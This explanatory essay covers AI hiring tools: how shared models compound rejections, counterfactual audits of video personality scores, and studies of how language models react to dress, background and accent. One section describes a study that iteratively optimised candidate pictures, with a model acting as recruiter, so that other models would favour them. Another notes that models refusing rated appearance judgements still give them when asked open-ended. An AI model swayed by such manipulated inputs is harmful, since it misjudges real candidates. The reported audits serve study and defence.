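A policy of hiring only people with a houseplant behind them would be silly and would lose a company good staff, but it is less clear that it would wrong the people rejected. Philosophers who defend the argument from scale think it generally wouldn't, because an employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently, and those it rejects can apply elsewhere. The policy would wrong them if the houseplant stood in for race, or if the job advertisement had promised to judge experience alone, but the wrong would then be the discrimination or the broken promise, not the arbitrariness.

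That reasoning depends on there being an elsewhere. Take ten employers, each of which rejects half its applicants, and a candidate who applies to all of them. If each has its own quirk, unrelated to the others', the chance that all ten reject her is

0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024

or about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same model with the same pass mark, the first rejection settles the other nine, and the chance is 1 in 2. Arrangements in between give figures in between:

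| How the ten employers decide | Candidates rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| Ten unrelated quirks | 1 in 1,024 |
| Five share a model, five have unrelated quirks | 1 in 64 |
| Two unrelated models, with five employers each | 1 in 4 |
| One shared model | 1 in 2 |

The average candidate gets through at five employers in every row, so a study that counted only rejections would find no difference between the rows. When employers' quirks are unrelated, nearly every candidate gets through somewhere. When all the employers use one model, half the candidates get through everywhere and the other half get through nowhere.

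Human interviewers' decisions aren't independent either, because interviewers share prejudices. Suppose half the candidates have an unpopular accent, and each interviewer rejects 80% of them but only 20% of the rest. About 1 candidate in 19 will be rejected by all ten interviewers, and about 1 in 9 of those with the accent. The overall rate is far worse than the 1 in 1,024 expected if the decisions were independent, but far better than the 1 in 2 expected if all ten decisions were identical.

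Real hiring software falls somewhere in the middle of the table. HireVue's many customers can choose different skills and pass marks. But employers may share a model without knowing it. Two vendors can build on the same general-purpose language model, or train on the same public collection of videos, and so make mistakes about the same people.

Shutting someone out of a large part of the job market does serious harm, so it needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. A rule that predicts performance has a justification because it helps employers, but a small gain in accuracy may not be enough to justify keeping the same people out everywhere.

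The remedy is for employers to use different models. Developers can often train several that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose there are four, and only one would reject a certain candidate. If ten employers all use that one, they all reject her. If each employer picks one of the four at random, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a million, and the employers lose almost no accuracy. This wouldn't help if all four models had learned from raters who favored candidates with bookshelves in the background, because they would then mark down the same people.

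Varying scores for identical answers, like Talenteria's, are a measurement fault, but they would let a candidate near the pass mark through at some employers. A perfectly consistent system would reject her every time, which is awkward for vendors that advertise consistency.

### What a ban would put in its place

If employers may not use software to infer character from appearance, people may make those inferences themselves. Some of Basch and colleagues' raters marked down an applicant for signs of Islam in the background, a reaction that software updates can't remove. A ban that sent every applicant back to an unstructured interview with a manager could easily leave some of them worse off.

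An employer can, however, score transcripts, as HireVue does, or have trained interviewers hold structured interviews. The objection therefore applies only where a company would otherwise rely on untrained interviewers. Many small firms probably do, but they are less likely to buy software for screening thousands of applicants.

Stark and Hutson's definition of "physiognomic AI" covers inferences about character, capability or future prospects from physical or behavioural characteristics, including the voice. A ban using this definition, read literally, would stop a call centre from using software to test whether applicants speak clearly. Stark and Hutson accept that their definition groups some seemingly benign technologies with harmful ones. A narrower rule could let employers score what a candidate did in the recording, such as speaking clearly, but forbid them to infer personality from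 it.

### If the signal really did predict performance

Suppose a large study, with real performance data and later applicants, showed that a score taken from appearance predicts who does the job well. No such study exists yet, and the Photo Big 5 study falls short because it used estimated pay.

If the score worked, the scientific argument against it would lose most of its force. Critics could still say that it measures grooming or family wealth and is misnamed.

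The argument from respect would still hold even if the predictions were accurate. The candidate would be no more able to foresee or dispute the inference, and the employer would still have to explain why her face or her living room was an acceptable thing to judge. It is the only one of the three arguments that would then count specifically against using appearance.

The argument from scale would also hold if the signal were proven to work, though employers would then have a benefit to weigh against it. Proof might even make the problem worse, because every employer will want to buy a signal that works. But the argument applies equally to a transcript model that many employers share, so it supports variety among hiring systems more than a ban on judging by appearance.

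## Tests of whether background, dress and lighting change video personality scores

Anyone with access to a hiring system can run a counterfactual test on it without knowing how the system works, though the test is easy to get wrong. Journalists in Munich ran one on a commercial product in 2021, and researchers have since applied the method to thousands of clips with computer-altered faces.

### Designing a counterfactual test

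The two versions of a video have to match in everything except the feature being tested. Someone who records an answer twice, first without glasses and then with them, will smile and pause at different moments, so a change in the score may not come from the glasses. Editing a single recording avoids this problem, because the tester can replace the background or darken the picture without changing the speaker's words or movements. Where editing won't look convincing, the tester needs several takes of each version, recorded in mixed order so that the speaker's growing boredom doesn't affect one version more than the other.

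Cutting a speaker out of her room may blur her hair, though, and saving the file again may degrade the picture. A careful tester therefore also makes a sham edit, using the same software to replace one plain wall with another. The effect of a bookshelf is then the difference in score between the bookshelf version and the sham version.

The tester also has to know how much scores vary when nothing changes. Suppose a system's scores for one unchanged file have a standard deviation of 0.3 on a ten-point scale. Any two scores for that file will differ by about 0.34 on average, so a tester who scores each version once and finds a gap of 0.4 has learned almost nothing. If she scores each version 20 times and compares the averages, the standard error of the difference falls to

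0.3 × √(2/20) ≈ 0.09

and a gap of 0.4 is then very unlikely to be chance.

Some software gives the same video exactly the same score every time, so repeat runs can't measure the spread in scores. Its scores may still change after trivial edits, such as trimming a tenth of a second of silence, so the tester can measure the spread across a batch of these edits instead.

Testing ten changes on five traits involves 50 comparisons, so the tester needs to correct for chance findings, for example with the Bonferroni method. A shelf in the background may raise one person's score and lower another's, so she also needs to test a range of people and should report their individual results as well as the average.

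### How much scores vary when nothing relevant changes

In early 2026, alongside its test of video interviews, Privacy International measured how much scores varied for identical written applications. Its researchers posted ten identical job advertisements and answered each with a copy of the same CV. On the recruitment platform Talenteria, the copies scored between 5.5 and 7.23 out of 10 for a legal job and between 1.9 and 3.3 for a technical one. Manatal, a second platform, scored the technical CV more consistently, giving eight of the ten copies a 28% match. But it gave identical copies of another CV, written by ChatGPT, matches as different as 55% and 78%.

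After the researchers set a pass mark of 6 on Talenteria, the software rejected two technical candidates who had scored 2.83 but did not reject others with the same score. The researchers suspect a technical fault. They used free trials of both platforms, and Talenteria says it has since changed its scoring logic and models.

Even with this much variation, a difference between two CVs can be clear. The CV that ChatGPT wrote for the technical post had an unfilled placeholder instead of a degree, yet it scored 4.57 on Talenteria nearly every time and never less than 4.4. The human-written CV never scored more than 3.3. The two ranges don't overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The cause is less clear because the CVs differed in many ways. ChatGPT had worked from the job description, so its CV may have scored higher because it repeated the advertisement's keywords.

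Rhea and colleagues' audit of Humantic AI and Crystal used a stricter standard than most, requiring a correlation of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, between two sets of scores for the same people. This is a common rule for tests used to make decisions about individuals. Crystal gave identical scores when they resubmitted the same résumés, both immediately and a month later. But its scores for plain-text and PDF versions of a résumé correlated at only 0.82 for dominance and 0.83 for influence, two of the four traits it reports. Random variation can't explain these differences. A software update during the roughly four months between the two runs might, but the file format seems the more likely cause.

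Humantic AI passed the file-format test, with correlations of at least 0.98. It failed when the researchers added a LinkedIn address, because the software permanently linked any email address and LinkedIn address that appeared in the same document. When the researchers later submitted PDFs that were blank except for the email address, they got the same personality scores as before. Submitting a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial" also changed the scores for the linked LinkedIn profile.

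This complicates testing, because a system that recognises a candidate may carry information over from one version to the next. Rhea and colleagues had to remove names, email addresses and usernames from the résumés before making any comparisons on Humantic AI. Testers of video software should likewise open a new account for each version, though that won't help if the software recognises faces.

Schellmann ran the opposite kind of test, keeping the candidate and questions the same but replacing the answers with a useless reading in German. Curious Thing still gave her 6 out of 9, compared with 8.5 for her normal answers in English. The company replied that nobody had tested its system in German before.

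She also read the German Wikipedia article to MyInterview, which scores the Big Five from recorded video. It rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the applicants her team had recruited. It transcribed her German as English nonsense that began "So humidity is desk a beat-up". A psychologist working with MyInterview said that the software had taken her personality traits from her voice.

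That may be true, since she was still using her own voice when she spoke German. But Fred Oswald, a professor of organisational psychology at Rice University, told Schellmann that intonation isn't a reliable sign of personality. Her test shows that the match score didn't depend on her saying anything relevant to the job. It can't show how much answers normally count, because Schellmann doesn't give a MyInterview score for herself answering the questions properly in English.

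### The Bavarian broadcaster's test of Retorio

The best-known test of a video product is the one that Bayerischer Rundfunk ran on Retorio's software, which came out in February 2021. Inverse describes how each change affected the Big Five scores:

| Person in the video | Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| White actress | Put on glasses | Less conscientious |
| White actress | Put on a headscarf | Much less neurotic |
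| Asian man | Bookshelf or picture behind him instead of a plain background | Much more conscientious, and significantly less neurotic |
| Black woman | Darkened video | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| People in these videos | Altered sound | Little effect |

The actress also changed her clothes and hair several times, and her scores varied widely.

The tests with the bookshelf and the darkened picture provide the strongest evidence, because the journalists could make both changes by editing. The bookshelf was a fake background, so the man didn't have to move or say anything differently. The actress presumably had to perform again each time she put something on, which leaves more room for accidental differences, such as small changes in her facial movements.

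If personality means a person's lasting habits, the bookshelf result shows that at least one of the man's scores was wrong, whatever he is really like, because he was equally conscientious in both versions. Retorio's defence is that such things count in a normal interview too, but that answers the objection only if the score measures the impression he makes.

Retorio's software was supposed to take into account the sound, which carries everything a candidate says. If altering the sound hardly affected the scores while changing the wallpaper did, the picture may have counted for more than the voice. That depends on how the journalists altered the sound. Adding a hiss or lowering the pitch, for example, would leave the words intact, so the test doesn't show that the software ignored what people said.

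Inverse reports the direction of each change but not its size in points, or how much the scores vary when the same clip is scored repeatedly. Words such as "much more" suggest large shifts, and the journalists' several hundred clips would have been enough to check for random variation. Still, a reader can't tell whether the bookshelf changed the man's scores by a tenth of the scale or by half of it.

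The software may have learned to associate dark pictures with unpleasant people, or it may have failed to detect a smile in the darkened video. Inverse mentions hints of racial bias, but darkening only a Black speaker's video can't show whether poor lighting does more harm to people with darker skin. Testing that would take videos of a Black speaker and a white speaker, each in normal and in reduced light. If darkening lowered the Black speaker's score by 0.6 points and the white speaker's by 0.2, the extra 0.4 would be evidence of greater harm.

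The test cannot show that anyone lost a job, because that depends on which traits an employer wants, where it sets the pass mark and whether a recruiter watches the recording anyway. Measuring the effect on hiring would require sending matched applications to employers that use the product and counting the invitations. The results apply to the software as it was in early 2021, and the company may have retrained it since.

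### The First Impressions videos

Vendors rarely let outsiders examine their models, so most academic research on this question uses a public video collection, ChaLearn First Impressions. ChaLearn, which organises machine-learning competitions, released it for contests in 2016 and 2017. It contains 10,000 clips of about 15 seconds, cut from more than 3,000 YouTube videos. The speakers, who were not applying for jobs, talk to a camera in English, often at home.

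Escalante and colleagues report that the labels came from about 2,500 crowd workers, who each compared pairs of clips. The workers judged five personality traits by choosing which person seemed more friendly (extraversion), authentic (agreeableness), organised (conscientiousness), comfortable (emotional stability) and imaginative (openness). They also chose which person they would rather invite to a job interview. They could answer "don't know" to any question.

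In all, the workers compared 321,684 pairs, so each clip appeared about 64 times. A standard statistical model then turned the choices into scores. It assumes that a clip with score a beats a clip with score b with probability

eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ)

and finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Two clips with equal scores each win half the time, while a lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance of winning. The organisers then rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

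Choosing between two people is easier than rating one person out of ten, and it avoids the problem of some raters being more generous than others. But no two workers judged the same pair, so the organisers measured agreement in a small separate check, in which 12 people all judged the same 100 pairs. Average disagreement was 0.72 for "organised" and 0.85 for "imaginative", on a scale from 0 (everyone chose the same answer) to 1 (the answers were evenly spread). People agreed more than they would by chance, but they still disagreed a lot.

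Workers labelled conscientiousness by choosing which of two strangers looked more organised, as opposed to sloppy. Given that wording, a worker with 15 seconds to decide could reasonably have taken a tidy room in the background as evidence.

### Whether the background helps a model predict impressions

Several teams concluded from these videos that the setting was useful. In *Combining Deep Facial and Ambient Features for First Impression Estimation*, Gürpinar, Kaya and Salah (2016) combined measurements of the face and the surroundings and reached an accuracy of 90.94%, 0.36 percentage points below that year's contest winner. In the 2017 contest, the winning system's whole-frame features alone predicted conscientiousness about as well as the voice did, at 0.892 in both cases.

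In *Background Hardly Matters*, Ras, Dotsch and colleagues (2019) disputed the earlier "scene" results because those measurements had always included the speaker's face. They also objected that the training and test clips overlapped, which lets a network do well on the test by remembering particular rooms. By their count, 83% of the test clips came from the same videos as 46% of the training clips.

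Ras and colleagues therefore divided the clips again, keeping all the clips from one video together. This gave them 6,744 clips for training, 1,580 for choosing the best version of each network and 1,676 for the final test. They trained networks on single frames in four ways:

- The face alone, cropped and aligned.
- The background alone, with the face covered by a plain block of colour and the picture cropped to show as little of the person as possible.
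- The face and the background together, using the two networks already trained on each and training only a final layer to combine them.
- The entire frame.

They repeated this with three networks. One was based on Deep Impression, an earlier personality model, and the other two were copies of ResNet18, a common image network. One copy had already been trained to recognise objects in a large photo collection. The table gives the correlation between each version's predictions and the crowd's labels, averaged over the five traits.

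| Network | Background alone, compared with face alone | Face and background, compared with face alone | Entire frame, compared with face alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Impression | Worse | Worse | Worse |
| ResNet18, no earlier training | Worse | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| ResNet18, trained on objects | Worse | Worse | No significant difference |

Adding the background never produced a significant improvement. But predictions from the background alone still correlated with the labels in all three networks, by far more than chance would explain. In the network trained on objects, the correlation was roughly 0.1 lower than for the face, judging by the test statistics. Some of the background's correlation may have come from clothes and posture, because Ras and colleagues covered only the face and left some of the body in view.

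The contests measured success by accuracy, while Ras and colleagues used correlation because a model can have high accuracy without telling people apart. *Behind the Screens* (Mujtaba and Mahapatra, 2025) unintentionally illustrates this. Its transcript-only model gave nearly everyone an interview score of about 0.507, with a standard deviation of 0.005, yet the model's accuracy was 0.880. The full model, which also used the face, scene and voice, reached only 0.913, so small gains from adding the scene are hard to interpret.

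These differences explain most of the conflict. The earlier gains were small, came from pictures that included the face, and may have been partly due to memorisation. The winning system of 2017 also analysed its scenes with a network trained to recognise objects. Ras and colleagues tested three networks, and only the one with that training did better with the entire frame than with the face. The difference was slight and could easily be chance. Most plausibly, a room helps a little in predicting how strangers will judge its owner, but adds hardly anything to what the face already provides. Running the older systems on the new division of clips, with the faces covered, would be a good way to check.

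Ras and colleagues measured only whether the background improved predictions, but it matters to a candidate if it changes them at all. If a network had ignored the background, adding it would have left the results the same. In two of the three networks, adding it made the results significantly worse, so it must have changed people's scores, mostly in the wrong direction. A likely reason is that the network had partly memorised the training rooms, which made the background look more reliable than it was when the final layer learned how much weight to give it.

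So these results are compatible with the Bavarian test. A bookshelf can be nearly worthless for predicting impressions and still shift a score.

### Altering the face itself

Mujtaba and Mahapatra ran a counterfactual test on the First Impressions videos at a larger scale than would be possible with actors. They changed the speaker's apparent gender, ethnicity or age, but not the voice, words, background or clothes.

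They used StyleGAN2, an image generator that produces realistic faces from lists of numbers. For each frame, software first found the list of numbers, z, that made the generator reproduce the speaker's face. The researchers then moved z some distance λ in a direction α, such as the one that leads from male to female faces, and generated a new picture:

new face = G(z + λα)

Here G is the generator. As a control, Mujtaba and Mahapatra also rebuilt each face without moving it in any direction. They found that this sham edit, which shows how much the rebuilding alone affects the scores, reduced accuracy only slightly.

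After dropping clips in which the speaker didn't face the camera, they had 6,680. They altered the men to look like women, the Black speakers to look white or Asian, and the people aged 40 or over to look younger. All three groups had lower average interview scores in the original labels. Then they simulated an employer that picks the 200 highest-scoring clips. The paper reports ratios between the groups' selection rates, from which the number of clips picked can be worked out:

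| Group altered | Share of the 200 if selection were proportional | Face-only model: rebuilt, then altered | Full model: rebuilt, then altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 83 | 34, then 140 | 47, then 112 |
| Black speakers | 25 | 8, then 27 | 11, then 12 |
| Aged 40 or over | 8 | 0, then 5 | 9, then 3 |

The result for gender is large in both models. Changing the men's faces while keeping their words and voices the same roughly quadrupled the number of men in the face-only model's top 200. The results for race and age are much less certain. When the full model scored the altered videos, Black speakers gained one place in the top 200 and older speakers lost six. The paper's main comparison covers only the face-only model, where all three groups gained places. Mujtaba and Mahapatra chose the cut-off of 200 after trying several, because it showed strong bias in the original labels, so other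 cut-offs would probably give smaller gaps.

To check whether the edits had worked, they trained a separate model to guess each speaker's gender, ethnicity and age. It recognised 85% of the men before the edit and 23% after it. For people aged 40 or over, the figure fell from 85% to 17%. But it still recognised 68% of the Black speakers, down from 92%, so many of those edits were too weak to test anything. The small change in the full model may therefore be due to weak edits rather than to how the model works.

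The men's result has the opposite problem. If the edit had changed only their apparent gender, they should have won about as many places as real women with similar labels, yet they took 140 of the 200 although they made up only 41% of the speakers. Mujtaba and Mahapatra say some overshooting is expected in a test of sensitivity, but it may mean the edit changed something else. Moving a face in the direction from male to female could also add make-up or a broader smile, and raters of these videos may have liked both. The altered faces also went through an extra step to remove visual flaws, which the rebuilt faces seem not to have had. The check on gender, ethnicity and age can't detect such side effects, but measuring smiles, brightness and sharpness before and after each edit could.

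## Tests of dress, setting and voice in multimodal language models

Unlike the models trained on the First Impressions clips, a multimodal language model can judge candidates without any hiring labels. It relies on whatever associations with suits and offices it learned in its general training. This method is already used for interview practice. *PolyInterview* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform based on language models that assesses the content of users' answers, their vocal delivery and their non-verbal behaviour.

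If a purpose-built scorer favours candidates with bookshelves behind them, its developer can look for that preference in the hiring labels it was trained on and replace them, but a prompted model has no such labels. However, anyone with access to a prompted model can test it, and image generators have made it easy to change a candidate's clothes or background. Researchers have therefore run far larger counterfactual tests on these models than the Bavarian journalists ran on Retorio's software, though nearly all of the tests use still pictures or short recordings.

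### Changing one feature of a portrait

Kolli and colleagues generated 500 portraits of people who don't exist. The portraits vary in age, sex, ethnicity and build, but all show a neutral face against a white background, without glasses or make-up. A second image generator then made about 50 versions of each portrait, each with a single change such as a beard, a nose piercing or a business suit, for a total of about 25,000 pictures. To save computing time, the team left out changes that were hard to see or nearly duplicated others, and tested 15,726 pictures covering 34 features.

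Six open models made 25 either/or judgements about each picture, such as competent or incompetent, honest or fraudulent, and wealthy or poor. Their instructions were to judge "based only on visible appearance" and to reply with a single letter. The experiment therefore measures what the models associate with a feature when asked to judge by looks, but it doesn't show whether they would use that feature when scoring an interview answer.

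For each feature, the researchers calculated a shift:

shift = share of favourable answers for the edited picture − share for the original

Suppose a model calls a man conscientious in 6 of its 12 answers about the plain portrait, and in 9 of 12 after an edit gives him thick-rimmed glasses. The shift is 9/12 − 6/12 = +0.25. The actual average shift for thick-rimmed glasses, across all the faces, models and judgements, was a little under +0.05. In the Bavarian test, Retorio's software rated an actress less conscientious when she wore glasses. The two results may not conflict, since conscientiousness is only one of the 25 judgements in the average, but systems may still differ in how they react to glasses.

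The average change can be small even when the results for some candidates change a lot. The edit made little or no difference in about 68% of cases, but in 18% it changed the share of favourable answers by at least 0.25.

About 15 of the 34 features (44%) accounted for nearly 80% of the total shift. Clothing, full beards and red lipstick had some of the largest effects, while freckles, moles and hair colour had almost none. Unflattering changes tended to matter more than flattering ones. The median shift, ignoring direction, was 0.167 for worn or distressed clothing and 0.121 for business dress. Messy hair shifted judgements more than five times as much as slicked-back hair. An audit that tests only flattering changes will therefore miss much of the effect.

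The size of the shift also depended on the trait being judged. Across all the edits, the average shift was about +0.244 for stylish against unstylish and +0.114 for wealthy against poor, but close to zero for honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness. This is mildly reassuring, because employers want to know whether candidates are reliable. But these averages include all 34 features, most of which have little effect, so a worn shirt could affect a rating of conscientiousness much more than they suggest.

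Kolli and colleagues' figures don't really support their claim that larger models show the same pattern with smaller effects. InternVL3, the largest of the six at 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), had large shifts in 13% of cases. So did Gemma-4, the smallest, which uses about 4 billion at a time. The two 12-billion models, Pixtral and Gemma-3, had the most, at 23% and 30%. The one clear improvement was from Gemma-3 to Gemma-4, where effects were 42% smaller on judgements of wealth and appearance and up to 58% smaller on judgements of personality. Gemma-4's newer design seems a better explanation for this than its size.

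### Separating clothes from camera framing

In the clothing tests, the researchers generated full-length pictures to show whole outfits, but compared them with the original head-and-shoulders portraits. The shift for a suit therefore includes the effect of seeing the rest of the person's body. Clothing accounts for well over half of the total shift, so this mismatch also affects the main result.

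Comparing one outfit with another largely avoids the problem, because both pictures are full-length. Kolli and colleagues' averages for young and elderly faces allow a rough version of this comparison:

| Clothing | Young: shift from portrait | Young: difference from casual | Elderly: shift from portrait | Elderly: difference from casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | +0.085 | +0.064 | +0.162 | +0.065 |
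| Casual | +0.021 | 0 | +0.097 | 0 |
| Worn or distressed | −0.174 | −0.195 | −0.148 | −0.245 |

For a young face, changing from casual clothes to a suit raises the share of favourable answers by about 6 percentage points, while changing to worn clothes lowers it by about 20. Buying a suit therefore helps a candidate with ordinary clothes only a little, but having only worn clothes is a serious disadvantage.

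Kolli and colleagues' finding that clothes matter more on older faces also becomes much weaker when outfits are compared with each other. Smart casual dress, for example, produced about twice the shift for elderly people as for young ones, but nearly every outfit did better on elderly faces by a similar amount, and the advantage of business over casual clothes was the same at both ages. The exception was worn clothing, which did only slightly better on elderly faces, so switching to it from casual clothes hurt the models' judgements of elderly people more than those of young people. The models also judged elderly people less favourably to begin with, which left more room for improvement, and the full-length view may have helped them whatever they wore.

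Build is different, because business dress itself does seem to matter more for heavier candidates. It beat casual clothes by 0.104 for obese people and 0.053 for thin people.

Most webcams show only a candidate's head and shoulders, so torn jeans would normally be out of view. Kolli and colleagues also left out two features from the Bavarian test, headscarves and bookshelves. They tested caps and beanies, and kept the background white throughout.

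### Which picture a model would hire

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, M R and colleagues (2026) changed the setting in pictures of job candidates and asked models directly which of two candidates they would recommend hiring. They started with 100 synthetic pictures of people and used an image generator to make each person more appealing as a job candidate while keeping their identity the same.

The researchers then tried to improve the edits further. In the method that worked best with most of the models, Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as a recruiter, chose between two edited versions and gave its reasons. Software used those reasons to write new editing instructions for the losing version. The process repeated until the votes were nearly even or 30 rounds had passed. The researchers did the same with pictures of hotels, houses and products.

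The researchers then had nine models choose between two pictures at a time. They showed each pair in both orders and set aside any choice that depended on the order. The table shows how often four of the models and a group of human participants picked each kind of picture, where 50% means no preference.

| Who chose | Task | Original | After one simple edit | After repeated edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
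| GPT-5.2 | All four | 33% | 57% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | All four | 27% | 53% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four | 30% | 54% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | All four | 22% | 57% | 73% |
| People | All four | 29% | 59% | 66% |
| People | Hiring only | 19% | 69% | 72% |

The other five models, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, gave similar results. In every task, including hiring, one simple edit raised a picture's chance of winning by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points.

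People reacted about as strongly as the models, and more strongly to job candidates than to hotels, houses or products. This gives some support to Retorio's defence that interviewers consider the same things, at least when they have only a picture to judge.

The study doesn't show how much of the effect came from dress or setting. The edits typically replaced casual clothes with a suit and a plain background with an office, cropped the picture to the head and shoulders, and added a smile, eye contact and perhaps a desk or tablet. When the researchers had the image generator apply a list of these changes to the original pictures, the results did slightly better than those of the repeated edits, so the changes work as a set. But the smile might account for most of the effect, as smiling mattered far more than the background in Cook and colleagues' experiment.

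Separating the effects of the suit and the office would take four versions of each candidate: one with neither, one with only the suit, one with only the office, and one with both. If models picked these versions 30%, 60%, 35% and 65% of the time, respectively (invented figures), the suit would add 30 percentage points and the office 5.

Some edits may also have changed the person. In a separate check, participants tried to match the original pictures to the edited ones. For 10 of the 100 job candidates, both participants who tried got it wrong.

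The results matter for the argument from scale, that employers should use different models so that no candidate loses out everywhere. The winning edits, selected with Gemini 3 Flash, also worked on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba. Kolli and colleagues found that their six models differed less in which features affected the results than in how large the effects were. If models from different companies all give higher ratings to candidates shown in a suit in an office, buying from different vendors will give candidates less of a second chance than the argument assumes.

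### Adding a written profile

Employers normally have more than a picture, and written qualifications may reduce the picture's influence. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which American adults assessed applicants for a customer-service job from a face and a written profile. Some saw ordinary photographs, which averaged 2.99 for attractiveness on a seven-point scale. Others saw the same profiles with AI-generated faces, which averaged 5.75. The more attractive faces raised hireability ratings by only 0.16 points out of 7, and the share of candidates who advanced to an interview barely changed, from 82.5% to 84.8%.

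That is a much weaker response than the preference for edited pictures in Cherep and colleagues' hiring task. One experiment varied the face and the other mostly varied its presentation, but the written profile probably explains some of the difference.

Alvero and colleagues also considered giving the same task to leading multimodal models. They first ran a small pilot with control images deliberately unrelated to the task. The models could identify what was in the images when asked, but they didn't consistently use that information in their hiring judgements. In *Visual Persuasion*, by contrast, the picture strongly affected the choice.

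The researchers didn't run the full experiment, and they treat the pilot as a check on their set-up rather than a finding. That seems right, because an employer would want a model to ignore an irrelevant image, and a model that does so might still react to a candidate's suit. But the pilot shows that a model can recognise what is in a picture without the picture affecting its decision, so experiments that supply only a picture may exaggerate the effect of dress in real hiring.

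### Models that decline to judge

A model can also refuse to judge someone by appearance. Kolli and colleagues worded their prompt to discourage refusals, but *CSR-Bench* (2026) counts refusal as the correct response. Its test items are questions such as whether a person is suitable for a job, where the only evidence is visible features such as clothing, facial expression or tattoos.

A model that refuses one form of a question may still answer another. *FairLens* (2026) tested models with multiple-choice and open-ended questions about an image described as a random snapshot of a job candidate. Open-ended questions that asked the model to name cues it considered misleading drew out reasoning based on appearance, even from models that reliably declined to answer the multiple-choice questions. An employer that asks for a paragraph of impressions may therefore get judgements that the model would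 refuse to give as a rating.

### Accents and voices

A speech model processes the recording itself rather than a transcript, so a candidate's accent and pitch can influence its output even if it recognizes every word correctly. Researchers can test this by having different people read the same text or by generating it in different synthetic voices.

In *VIBE*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to hiring. They told 12 audio models to act as a senior HR manager, listen to a candidate's interview response, and assess the person's competence, interaction style, cultural fit and pay. In the recordings, 406 speakers from six first-language groups all read the same English paragraph.

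Lin and colleagues score how differently a model treats groups, from 0 to 100. With two groups, the score is the percentage of the model's answers for one group that would have to change to match the mix of answers for the other. If a model recommended high pay for 60% of men and 50% of women, and low pay for everyone else, its score for pay would be 10.

The average for accent was 2.3 in the candidate review, compared with 12.3 when the same models suggested hobbies for the speakers. Only one model, DeSTA, showed a statistically significant accent difference in the candidate review, and four scored exactly zero. In a second set of recordings, which had fewer speakers but many more sentences from each, the average was 2.0, and 7 of the 12 models showed a significant difference. Accents seem to affect these models' hiring judgements, but only slightly.

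The task may be part of the reason, because the speakers were reading set text instead of answering an interview question. A model that gives them all the same poor review will score zero, however it would review real answers. A high score also shows only that groups received different reviews, so an employer can't tell from it which accent did worse.

Other voice studies measure outcomes less related to hiring. *The Voice Behind the Words* (Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues, 2026) used voice-cloning software to ask three speech models the same questions in six English accents. The models replied with advice, and another model rated each reply's helpfulness from 1 to 5. These ratings measure the quality of the advice a speaker gets, which may have little to do with how the same speaker would score as a candidate.

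Averaged over all three models, accent had no significant effect on these ratings. Direct comparisons were more sensitive, and replies to Eastern European voices won 142 and lost 192, more losses than chance would explain. Eighteen people who compared replies without knowing the accents rated those to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those to American voices. Replies to Indian voices did at least as well as replies to American ones, so the models didn't penalise every accent from outside Britain and the United States.

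Each accent was represented by only one male and one female voice. Replies to the Eastern European woman received the lowest ratings, but because she was the only such speaker, the effect of her accent can't be separated from that of the rest of her voice. Speech recognition errors may also explain part of the result. LFM2-Audio, which had a large gap of 0.59 points between its best- and worst-treated accents, transcribed speech much less reliably than the other two models. In a companion study of the same three models and accents, *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), LFM2-Audio's replies to the Eastern European woman were shorter than those to the Eastern European man but stayed closer to the question.

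When the researchers in the six-accent study asked the models to name a speaker's accent, the models were right 19.4% of the time, barely better than the 16.7% expected from guessing. They nearly always answered that the speaker was American. For anyone auditing a hiring system, a model's failure to name an accent is therefore poor evidence that the accent has no effect on its output.

*VoiceBBQ* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2025) measures how far a model's answers lean towards stereotypes. It is based on a written benchmark of short passages about people, each followed by a question that invites a stereotype. The researchers converted the passages to speech in American and British accents. They used 16 synthetic voices, which makes the results less dependent on any one speaker.

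Choi and colleagues tested two models and found that the speaker's voice affected LLaMA-Omni more than Qwen2-Audio. On questions about social class where the passage contained the answer, switching between male and female voices changed LLaMA-Omni's bias score by 5.3 percentage points and didn't change Qwen2-Audio's. Changing the accent moved LLaMA-Omni's score by up to 5.2 points, depending on the topic, and Qwen2-Audio's by at most 2.9. The researchers had expected Qwen2-Audio to be more sensitive because its developers trained the part that processes sound together with the rest of the model. An employer probably can't predict a model's sensitivity to voices from its design, and would need to test it.

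People who worry about accent discrimination rarely have American or British speakers in mind, so small differences in how a model treats these two groups are weak evidence of how it would treat, for example, a Vietnamese speaker of English.

Traces of an accent can also remain in a transcript. When Kharchenko and colleagues added accent markers to written interview answers, about half of the language models they tested showed no significant bias. The strongest evidence of bias came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of the larger models, which is another reason to doubt that increasing a model's size is enough to remove bias.

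### Newer models and full interviews

These experiments include GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their developers have since released more capable models. There seem to be no published tests of dress, setting or accent on the current leading models that are comparable. The improvement from Gemma-3 to Gemma-4 suggests the size of the effects can change a lot between releases, so employers shouldn't assume the older figures still apply.

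There is also very little evidence on video. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) shows models a clip of a person and asks whether that person is qualified for a particular profession. The people in the clips vary in age, gender and skin tone, and gender influenced the open models' answers more than age or skin tone did. But the test doesn't vary clothes or rooms. For tone of voice, *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) tests whether a model can choose a reply that suits the speaker's emotion. It doesn't test whether a cheerful candidate would get a higher score than a nervous one giving the same answer.

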